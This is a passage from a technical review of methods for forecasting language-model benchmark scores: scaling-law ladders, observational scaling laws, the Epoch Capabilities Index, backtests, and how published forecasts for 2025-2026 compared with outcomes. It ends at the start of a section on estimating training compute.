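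The studies differ most in how far they extrapolate. Apple extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7 in compute. The largest small model in the ladder study used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/80 of the compute for the 7B target and 1/200 of the compute for the 13B target. Over a short distance, a smooth curve through the nearest measured accuracies is unlikely to be far off. A longer forecast depends more on where the curve bends and levels off, which a two-step method can estimate from a well-measured accuracy curve.

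#### Evidence on distance

Other experiments show that neither method has a fixed range. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a two-step forecast based on the Llama 3 recipe. A model trained with 8 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit matched the predicted curves for both task loss and benchmark score. This forecast extrapolated slightly further than Apple's, so two-step methods do not always fail over such distances.

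One-step methods can also extrapolate across a much larger gap in compute than they did at Apple. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate, without predicting loss first.

Forecasts are still harder to make across larger gaps in compute. Bhagia and colleagues found that cutting the compute for their ladder of small models to 0.1% of the 7B model's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. But with the full ladder, they forecast a 32B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points, even though that model used almost 600 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder.

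Predictions of loss become less accurate the further they extrapolate beyond the fitted compute. *Meta Models* (2026) tests this on Delphi, a public series of models trained at increasing scale with the same recipe. Its method, which corrects a standard scaling law with a machine-learning model, missed the loss by 0.005 at about 3 times the largest fitted compute, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. The standard scaling law alone had an average error of 0.149 over the same runs. On a benchmark where accuracy changes by a point or two for every 0.01 of loss, an error of 0.032 would put the accuracy forecast off by about 3 to 6 points, and an error of 0.149 by about 15 to 30.

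Together, the two studies give little reason to think that predicting in either one step or two is better in general. Their results are what we would expect from the statistical theory if the amount of data and the shape of the curves matter more than the number of steps.

### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher could separate these explanations with a single ladder that has saved checkpoints, several amounts of text per parameter and a range of at least a thousandfold in compute. The researcher would fit both methods to the same models and change one condition at a time:

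- Fit the accuracy curve to finished models only, then to all checkpoints. If the two-step method leads only with the checkpoints, its advantage comes from the extra data.
- Give both methods the same floor and ceiling for accuracy, first fixed in advance and then estimated. If the one-step method leads only when they are fixed in its formula alone, its advantage comes from the tighter restrictions.
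- Fit models with 20 tokens per parameter, then models with varying amounts. This would show whether the one-step method depends on a single input.
- Remove the largest models from the fit one by one, so that the distance to the target grows from 5 times to 200 times. If distance explains the disagreement, the ranking should reverse along the way.
- Put the target's true loss into the accuracy curve, as Bhagia and colleagues did. The error that remains belongs to the accuracy curve, and the change in error comes from the predicted loss.

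Some of this requires no new training, because Apple has released the losses and benchmark results of its models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses those data, among others, to calculate the highest forecast among curves that fit the small models about equally well. The same calculation for one-step and two-step fits would show which method's forecasts the data constrain more.

The researcher should also train each small model more than once from different random starting points, because a more recent comparison found that chance differences between runs can change the forecast substantially.

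### When small models score near zero

Both studies used benchmarks on which small models already do better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs less than 5 points above chance, and Bhagia and colleagues excluded two benchmarks because their results were too noisy. A forecaster who cannot choose the benchmark should expect larger errors. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho ran a broader test of downstream scaling laws, which predict benchmark results. Only a minority of the laws extrapolated reliably, according to the summary in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

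The newest direct comparison shows how both methods can fail. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the GSM8K score of Delphi's largest model, which was trained with 10²³ FLOP and solved 25.9% of the problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2%.

The two-step method predicted a score near zero each time, which was 16 to 24 points too low, depending on how many small models the researchers included. The loss on worked solutions kept falling as the models grew, but the accuracy curve was fitted only to near-zero scores, so it could not show where accuracy would begin to rise. A one-step logistic curve was 13 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and still 12 points too low with models of up to 10²² FLOP. The researchers used slightly different sets of runs for the two methods,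 so the gap between their errors is little evidence that one method is better.

They then added scores from eleven stronger models, built by other developers, to fill in the missing part of the two-step method's accuracy curve. This fixed the curve but exposed errors in the predicted loss. The largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in loss causes a large error in accuracy. Developers also can't use this fix if their next model will be stronger than any public one.

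#### Making the benchmark easier

van Adrichem and colleagues had more success with a one-step method that adds hints. They gave each model varying amounts of help, for instance by showing it part of a worked solution, until even small models solved some problems. More help turned out to act much like more compute. Leaving aside the floor and ceiling, their formula is

Accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

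C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic curve. The small models' scores with hints determine the constants, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

The most accurate version blended each model's predictions for the next word with those of a second model that had seen the solution. When fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, it forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points, across a thousandfold increase in compute. Over nine choices of which small models to fit, the average error was 3.3 points. But these results relied on averaging several runs for most compute budgets. With only one run per budget, as in the two-step test, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

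The hints work because they provide information about accuracy at scales where the plain score provides almost none. Without them, a forecaster must get that information from stronger models or make an assumption about the curve.

A forecast can also use both loss and past accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on a model's earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. Averaging the loss over all tokens, as the usual two-step method does, evidently discards information that helps predict accuracy.

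### What one developer's recipe cannot show

A ladder shows what more compute does when everything else about training stays the same. Across the field, however, compute has grown alongside better data, new algorithms and more post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The fitted constants are also specific to one training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on ordinary web text, their formula again fitted eight general benchmarks well, but scores on code and maths fell to chance. A forecast based only on those models' compute would have badly overestimated their ability to program.

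Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that models with similar training compute vary widely because post-training brings out abilities that the original training left hidden. Bhagia et al. and Krajewski et al. tested models on short questions and exercises before any post-training, so their results provide little evidence about agents that work through long tasks with tools.

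The models were also trained with much less compute than the leading developers use. Apple's largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP and the ladder study's 13B target model used about 4 × 10²³, compared with roughly 10²⁵ for the largest run of 2023.

The researchers knew exactly how much compute and text their target models would use. A developer planning its own next model knows this too, and can reasonably expect errors of 2 to 4 points on suitable benchmarks. Someone forecasting the best score any model in the world will have two years from now must also predict the compute, the training recipe and the date. The errors in these experiments don't include that uncertainty.

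## Predicting one capability from others across published models

Most forecasters can't afford to train a ladder of small models, and such a ladder is a poor guide to models that other developers train differently. Forecasters can instead use the hundreds of models that developers have published in many sizes, many of which researchers have tested on the same benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used such results to predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others.

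### How an observational scaling law works

A family of models that share a training recipe, such as Llama 2, usually comes in only three to five sizes, which are too few for a reliable curve. Pooling many families gives more data, but some families get much more capability than others out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying abilities determine a model's score on every task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Their method has four steps:

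1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each common benchmark. Theirs had 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and other subjects.
2. Reduce the table to a few principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The weights of the first are chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains.
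3. Fit a logistic curve from the components to the score on the target task, using the weaker models.
4. Convert the result into the compute that a reference family would need to do equally well.

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks, so it works as a latent capability factor. The second gives more weight to maths and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

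Leaving aside an adjustment for guessing, the fitted curve is

Accuracy = σ(P), where P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three components, and the forecaster estimates the β weights and α for each target task. Within most families, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). For a single family, the method therefore gives the same kind of curve as a one-step logistic fit of accuracy against compute.

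The last step uses this straight line to convert P into training compute. The researchers fit P = w × log(C) + b to the reference family, Llama 2, where C is training compute, and solve for C. Suppose P is 0 for a Llama 2 model trained with 10²² FLOP and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. A model from another family with a P of 1 is then equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOP, even if its developer used only 10²². The conversion depends on the task, so a model trained mostly on code may be equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with more compute when the task is programming than when it is a test of common sense.

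### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested the curves on the other 30. Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, were ones that earlier researchers had called emergent because accuracy seemed to jump at a certain scale. With dozens of models plotted, accuracy followed a steep but smooth curve. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where accuracy would climb. They had to quarter the compute limit for the arithmetic tasks because too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores.

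The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas again predicted the scores accurately. This is better evidence than the first test because they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit these models.

The method also works for models whose developers don't disclose training compute. Ruan and colleagues used much weaker models to accurately predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents. They did the same for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, a similar benchmark. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. However, the AgentBench test held out only two models and the AgentBoard test only one, so they don't show how large the errors usually are.

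The same approach can forecast whether a technique will keep helping as models improve. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to maths scores without step-by-step reasoning and another to scores with it, and found that the benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew markedly with capability. The benefit of also taking a vote among five answers grew much less. Twelve well-chosen models out of the 47 were enough to reproduce these trends, so testing a new benchmark or technique this way doesn't have to be expensive.

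#### Why compute predicted less well

When Ruan and colleagues used training compute as the predictor instead, the curve fitted the weaker models less closely and had much larger errors on the stronger ones. They attribute this to differences in efficiency between model families. For example, Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, both released in September 2023, score about 112 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Falcon-180B has about 25 times as many parameters, so Mistral 7B would have needed about 25 times as much training text to use the same compute. Both scores are uncertain by several points, but a 25-fold difference in compute would normally produce a clear difference in score.

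The comparison doesn't show that a two-step forecast through the components would beat a one-step forecast from compute. In the test, the forecaster already had the stronger models' scores on the eight common benchmarks. The observational law was therefore subject only to error in the second step, from general capability to the target score, while the compute curve was subject to error in both. Before a model exists, its components must also be predicted, which adds the first step's error back. Pimpale and colleagues later backtested two-step forecasts of this kind, predicting the first component from the release date.

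### Do the components measure ability or size?

An observational law can predict well even if its components don't correspond to real abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant component is largely a stand-in for model size. (Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.) If larger models do better at everything, their scores on all benchmarks will rise together, and a statistical method will find one strong common factor whether or not the benchmarks test a common ability.

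Kearns examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation shared by the tasks, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores. It also allows for errors specific to one task, such as those caused by confusing instructions, which principal components mix in with ability. No single factor dominated in this model, where the largest three explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

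The dominant factor probably split up because the alternative model also put the scores on a logistic scale, not because it added model size. A version with that scale but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor seems to come at least partly from fitting straight lines to scores that follow S-shaped curves.

To compare predictions, Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and fitted the held-out task's scores on the lower-scoring 80% of models. The table gives the average squared error on the top 20%, using a transformed score scale with no upper limit.

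| Predictor | Error on the top models | Tasks with a lower error than size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3.561 | – |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 19 of 19 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 19 of 19 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on 12 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 18% of the time. Kearns found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.637). One task, working out when events happened, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages.

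It is more informative that the components predicted better than the number of parameters on every task. They could not have done so if they only stood in for that number, so they must also reflect other differences between models, perhaps in the amount or quality of training text. Kearns did not test training compute, which might have come closer to the components' accuracy because it depends on the amount of text as well as on size.

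Kearns's concern still matters for forecasting because a relation fitted when better models were also larger may not hold once developers improve small models without making them larger. Economists face the same comparability problem with surrogate outcomes.

### The Rosetta Stone model

Principal component analysis requires a nearly complete table of benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs. A table covering several years of progress has far more gaps, because developers rarely run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compiled such a table, and only about a fifth of its cells have scores.

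Their formula, σ(α(C − D)), handles the gaps by estimating a difficulty D for each benchmark and a capability C for each model. If an old model and a middle one took the same easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one took the same hard benchmark, the formula can compare the old model with the new one. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. Giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes both. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

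The equal spacing of these units depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. With a different curve, the models could rank in the same order but have larger gaps between the best ones, so a trend that is steady on the logistic scale would accelerate on the new one. The scale also depends on the choice of benchmarks. For example, splitting one benchmark into two halves doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same.

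Ho and colleagues checked the formula against the scores it was fitted to and found an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Another analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and maths. The researchers suggest that when a benchmark depends heavily on such a difference, extrapolating its own scores may work better than predicting them from general capability.

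Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty, which would make a forecast based on general capability predict high scores too late.

#### From capability to time horizon

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so the researchers also converted capability into METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 0.62. The fitted relation, with the horizon in minutes, is

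Time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 3 hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. The best models' capability rises by an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months, close to the 131 days that METR calculated from its own data.

Ho and colleagues extend the trend for three years and forecast a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028. Their formula converts this to about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The paper gives 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. If these are round-the-clock weeks, most of the discrepancy could be due to rounding, because a capability of 4.4 gives 11 weeks and 4.5 gives 17. If they are 40-hour working weeks, the published figure is only 680 hours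 and doesn't match the formula.

The horizon grows exponentially with capability, so an extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens it by 45%. Over three years, the two ends of the interval for the trend lead to capabilities 0.66 units apart, and so to horizons that differ by a factor of about 11. The forecast also assumes that a relation estimated from models with horizons of a few hours at most will still hold for tasks that take months.

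#### The view from September 2024

Ho and colleagues' straight-line forecast from September 2024 was only slightly too low for the following year. They had deliberately chosen a very hard start date, since reasoning models appeared that month and set every later record.

That result depends on which earlier models a forecaster includes. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 at 126 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A straight line fitted to these five predicts about 131 points for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Five models is a very small sample, and GPT-4 scored unusually high for its time, which flattens the line. But a forecaster who relied only on these recent records would have underestimated GPT-5 by more than a year of progress at the current pace.

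### The index since then

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. The index also has separate versions for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which could suit forecasts for a single field better than the general index.

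At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 points (90% interval 159 to 166). Epoch AI found that the best scores among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Two lines with different slopes have therefore replaced the single straight line that Ho and colleagues drew through the whole period.

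Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, including straight lines, exponentials and curves that reach infinity on a set date. The researchers fitted each shape to earlier data and scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a combined maths score. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the data do not determine the growth rate precisely.

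The timing of the change is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting an acceleration dated it to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Whatever the true date, a forecaster in September 2024 could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because almost none existed yet.

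The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task. The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and maths, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A forecaster who uses the general index to predict scores in law or medicine could therefore expect progress too soon.

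Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to data up to the start of September, predicts 168 points for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the trend, and for the scatter of individual models around the line.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to compare the models tested in more than 12,000 academic papers with the best public model at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. A forecaster who collects a benchmark's results from academic papers could therefore easily underestimate the best current score and start the forecast too low.

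### From a score to a date

Both methods predict one score from others, so a forecaster can test a dozen existing models on a new benchmark and estimate how the rest would do. The curve also shows how capable a model must be to reach, say, 80%. Forecasting when developers will build such a model requires a further step, which is to predict capability from time or compute.

Ho and colleagues predicted general capability from time. Using compute instead would turn the method into a structural chain, from compute to general capability to the score. They also estimated the effect of compute within three generations of Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same. A tenfold increase in compute raised capability by 0.28 units in one generation and by 0.46 in another, so the first link of the chain is already quite uncertain.

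Compute also accounts for only part of the trend. If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, the average of the Llama estimates implies a rise of 0.23 to 0.30 units a year, about half of the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed among the best models. They attribute the rest to algorithmic progress and use it to estimate the rate of that progress. A forecast from compute has to predict algorithmic progress separately, whereas a line fitted against the date includes both without separating them.

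## Backtests on dated model releases

Forecasters can use backtests to compare training compute and release date as starting points for a forecast.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual ones. Averages are easier to predict because errors on different tasks can cancel. If a forecaster misses each of 25 tasks by about 15 points and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of the average will be off by about 3 points. Errors on similar tasks tend to be correlated, so the real gain is smaller. Ho and colleagues note that Owen also found forecasting especially difficult before scores reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

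### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues compared compute and release date on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. The six benchmarks tested instruction following, competition maths, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

The researchers predicted each score from compute or release date, either directly or through a measure of general capability. That measure was either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or the Elo rating from the website Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes.

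The first step was fitted only to frontier models because the goal was to predict the best performance available, not the average. A model is on the frontier if no model with less compute, or with an earlier release date, scored higher. The first step uses a straight line to link the input to general capability, and the second uses a logistic curve, fitted to all the models, to link general capability to the benchmark score. The one-step routes use a logistic curve fitted to frontier models.

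For the backtest, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They tested each route on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error on frontier models in percentage points. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more.

| Intermediate variable | From training compute | From release date |
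|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding a measure of general capability as an intermediate step reduced the error in three of the four cases, and the two most accurate methods did not use compute. Forecasting from release date through the first component cut the error by about a third compared with forecasting from the date directly. But compute was slightly more accurate than release date in single-step forecasts, so the date's advantage comes entirely from the two-step methods.

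#### Where the errors came from

A second test by the same researchers roughly indicates which step caused the errors. They put each later model's actual general capability into the logistic curve and predicted only the benchmark score. The error was 6.8 points with capability measured by the first component and 8.0 with Elo. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the variance formula for two-step fits implies that predicting the first component added about 4.6 points of error when the prediction used the date and 8.0 when it used compute. For Elo, the added error was about 5 points with the date and 18 with compute. These figures are approximate because the second test covered all models, while the full backtest covered only those on the frontier.

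The failure to forecast Elo from compute is surprising because a straight line fitted the frontier models closely, with an R² above 0.91 for every combination of input and capability measure. Post-training is a likely cause because it makes answers more appealing to users but does not count towards training compute, so newer models may have received higher ratings than expected from their compute. A line fitted against release date includes these improvements if they arrive steadily.

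The second test also predicted the score directly from compute and from release date. Across all models, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the date, because developers release large and small models in the same month and the date doesn't distinguish them. This matters much less at the frontier, so compute is more useful for predicting the score of a particular model whose size is known, while the date is at least as good for predicting the best score at a given time.

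#### How much weight the comparison can bear

The differences between most of the routes are small compared with the likely noise. Each test group contained at most ten models, only some of them on the frontier, and the researchers skipped any group with no frontier models. One unusual model could change the order of the routes. The six benchmarks aren't independent tests, since they were all run on the same models. The frontier also depends on the input, because a small, efficient model can be the best for its compute without being the best of its time. The two columns of the table therefore probably cover somewhat different models.

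The compute figures leave out post-training and the compute a model uses while answering. For models trained on more text than is efficient, Pimpale and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to predict each model's loss, then replaced its actual compute with the least compute needed to reach that loss. Their compute input is therefore a predicted loss expressed in FLOP. None of the six routes used a measured loss, so the backtest does not cover structural chains like the Llama 3 recipe.

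### A larger test with compute alone

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a backtest on the same six benchmarks with thousands of models. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of training compute, placed so that 98% of models scored below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually about three months later.

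The curve's error is the difference between 98% and the share of later models that scored below it. This error averaged 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. On a measure that also counts how far each model's score was from the curve, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth.

The first measure barely penalises a curve that is far too high, because the error is only 2 points even if every model falls below it. The error can exceed 2 points only when later models beat the curve more often than intended. That happened mainly in competition maths and, to a lesser extent, in instruction following. On the other four benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 points.

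The researchers also estimated the highest score that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% in competition maths and from 15% to 52% on the test of professional knowledge. Training on more text probably explains part of both increases, because the estimate holds model size constant but lets compute vary. Even so, a curve of maths scores against compute would need frequent refitting.

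The backtest supports compute as a guide to what developers can achieve within the range of compute they have already used. It provides little evidence about larger models, because the researchers tested each curve only where the compute of the earlier and later models overlapped. They also compared compute with a flat line, which represents no progress, rather than with a trend over time.

### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

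Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test than backtests, because nobody can adjust the method to the outcome. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents by predicting Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. Using the first principal component in place of Elo had done slightly better in the backtest, but they chose Elo because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate that component.

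Besides SWE-bench Verified, they chose Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for agents with a few simple tools, based on their own tests of 17 models, and another for agents with the best public set-ups.

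The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the same benchmarks at around the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers and the best results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple tools | Forecast, best set-up | Median survey forecast | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
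| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For agents with the best set-ups, the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, although the score of 1.13 comes from only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast might be conservative, because METR had put little effort into improving the performance of the agents it tested.

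The forecast of 54% for simple tools should be compared with results from a similarly simple agent, since developers usually report results with their own set-ups. The maintainers of SWE-bench test models in a minimal agent that has only a command line. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the best score in that test was 76.8%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 76.4% for the same model and the same kind of agent. The forecast was about 22 percentage points too low. Pimpale and colleagues stopped their agent after 50 messages, which may account for some of the difference, but they also gave it more tools than the minimal agent has.

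The forecasts implied that better tools and instructions would add 33 points, but the actual gap was about 4. The forecast for simple tools assumed that agents would use no extra compute while answering. By January 2026 the leading models reasoned at length whatever tools they had, so they probably no longer needed much of the help that elaborate set-ups used to provide. Treating agents with simple and elaborate set-ups as one group would have made the forecast error smaller.

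#### Dates for a fixed score

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach fixed scores. They expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best set-ups (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027), and in January 2028 with simple tools. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of mostly developer-reported scores on the site There's AI For That, shows Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April 2026. By 1 September, according to Vals AI, ten models had passed 90% with the minimal agent, and the best had reached 97%. The forecast for the best set-ups was therefore too early by about six months at most, and the forecast for simple tools was at least 16 months too late.

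The forecast for agents with the best set-ups was 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it solved every task in the 35-task subset that the company uses. Agents therefore passed 90% before the interval began, at least on that subset. On RE-Bench, agents reached the expert level about a year before the central forecast of December 2026, but within the interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

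To improve the method, it helps to know which step failed, but this is hard to establish with Elo ratings because a rating only has meaning relative to the other models on the site. A forecast of a 2026 rating assumes the early 2025 pool of models, which has since changed.

### Forecasts by people

The survey respondents were close on most benchmarks. Besides the three in the table, they forecast 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. Respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a broader group would have done. Some who explained their Cybench forecast had not extrapolated past scores, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

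The forecasters did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue helps pay for computing power, so an error like this could carry into a forecast that derives capabilities from spending and training compute. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor-of-two error in spending shifts the compute forecast by only about five months.

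Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public and professional-level forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts, made from August 2025 on, were higher than most. Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

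Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts were about halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd had also thought of progress in percentage points, but on a logistic curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement in capability as going from 10% to 20%.

A logistic forecast can depend heavily on which early score it starts from. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in late 2024 and 41% a year later. A logistic curve through those two points predicts about 89% for mid-September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from that result would have predicted only about 54%.

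Todd's March 2025 article named four drivers of progress: training on text, reinforcement learning, extra compute while answering, and better tools for agents. All four have continued as Todd expected, but several of the article's figures for the end of 2026 were too low. A structural chain needs the right rate for each cause as well as the right causes.

### Steady growth and a change of trend

When compute grows steadily, a backtest cannot separate its effect from the effect of everything else that improves over time. Suppose compute has grown fourfold every year and a capability score has risen by 10 points every year. One forecaster predicts 10 points a year, and another predicts 10 points for each fourfold increase in compute. Their forecasts match for every past year, so they score the same in any backtest. But if compute only doubles next year, the first still predicts 10 points and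 the second predicts 5.

Short test periods also hide errors in the growth rate. Pimpale and colleagues used some that lasted only two months. A method that gets yearly growth wrong by 10 points will be off by less than 2 points after two months, which is hard to see when individual models scatter by 8 points. After two years, the error would be 20 points.

A forecaster needs time to notice a change in trend. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in capability growth and found that their method detected it after two to three months with moderate noise. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also has a high rate of false alarms, so a forecaster who refits quickly will respond to some of them, but waiting means missing the first months of a real change.

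Todd's compromise between two trends is reasonable. If the fast and slow trends are equally likely, a forecast halfway between them gives the smallest average squared error, even though it will be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if the slow one does. A forecaster could do better by publishing both outcomes with their probabilities and naming the evidence that would favour one of them. For compute-based methods, that evidence would include data on chips, spending and training methods, which a curve fitted to scores leaves out.

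## What the public record reveals about compute and algorithmic progress

Forecasters who use compute need to know how much of it past models used and how much algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. Effective compute combines the two as A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier for algorithmic progress since some reference year. If A has risen from 1 to 4, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should perform as well as one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the reference year's methods.

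Training compute (C) is the number of operations used to train a model, but outsiders can't count them for most leading models. Nobody can count algorithmic efficiency (A) directly, so researchers infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same performance.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

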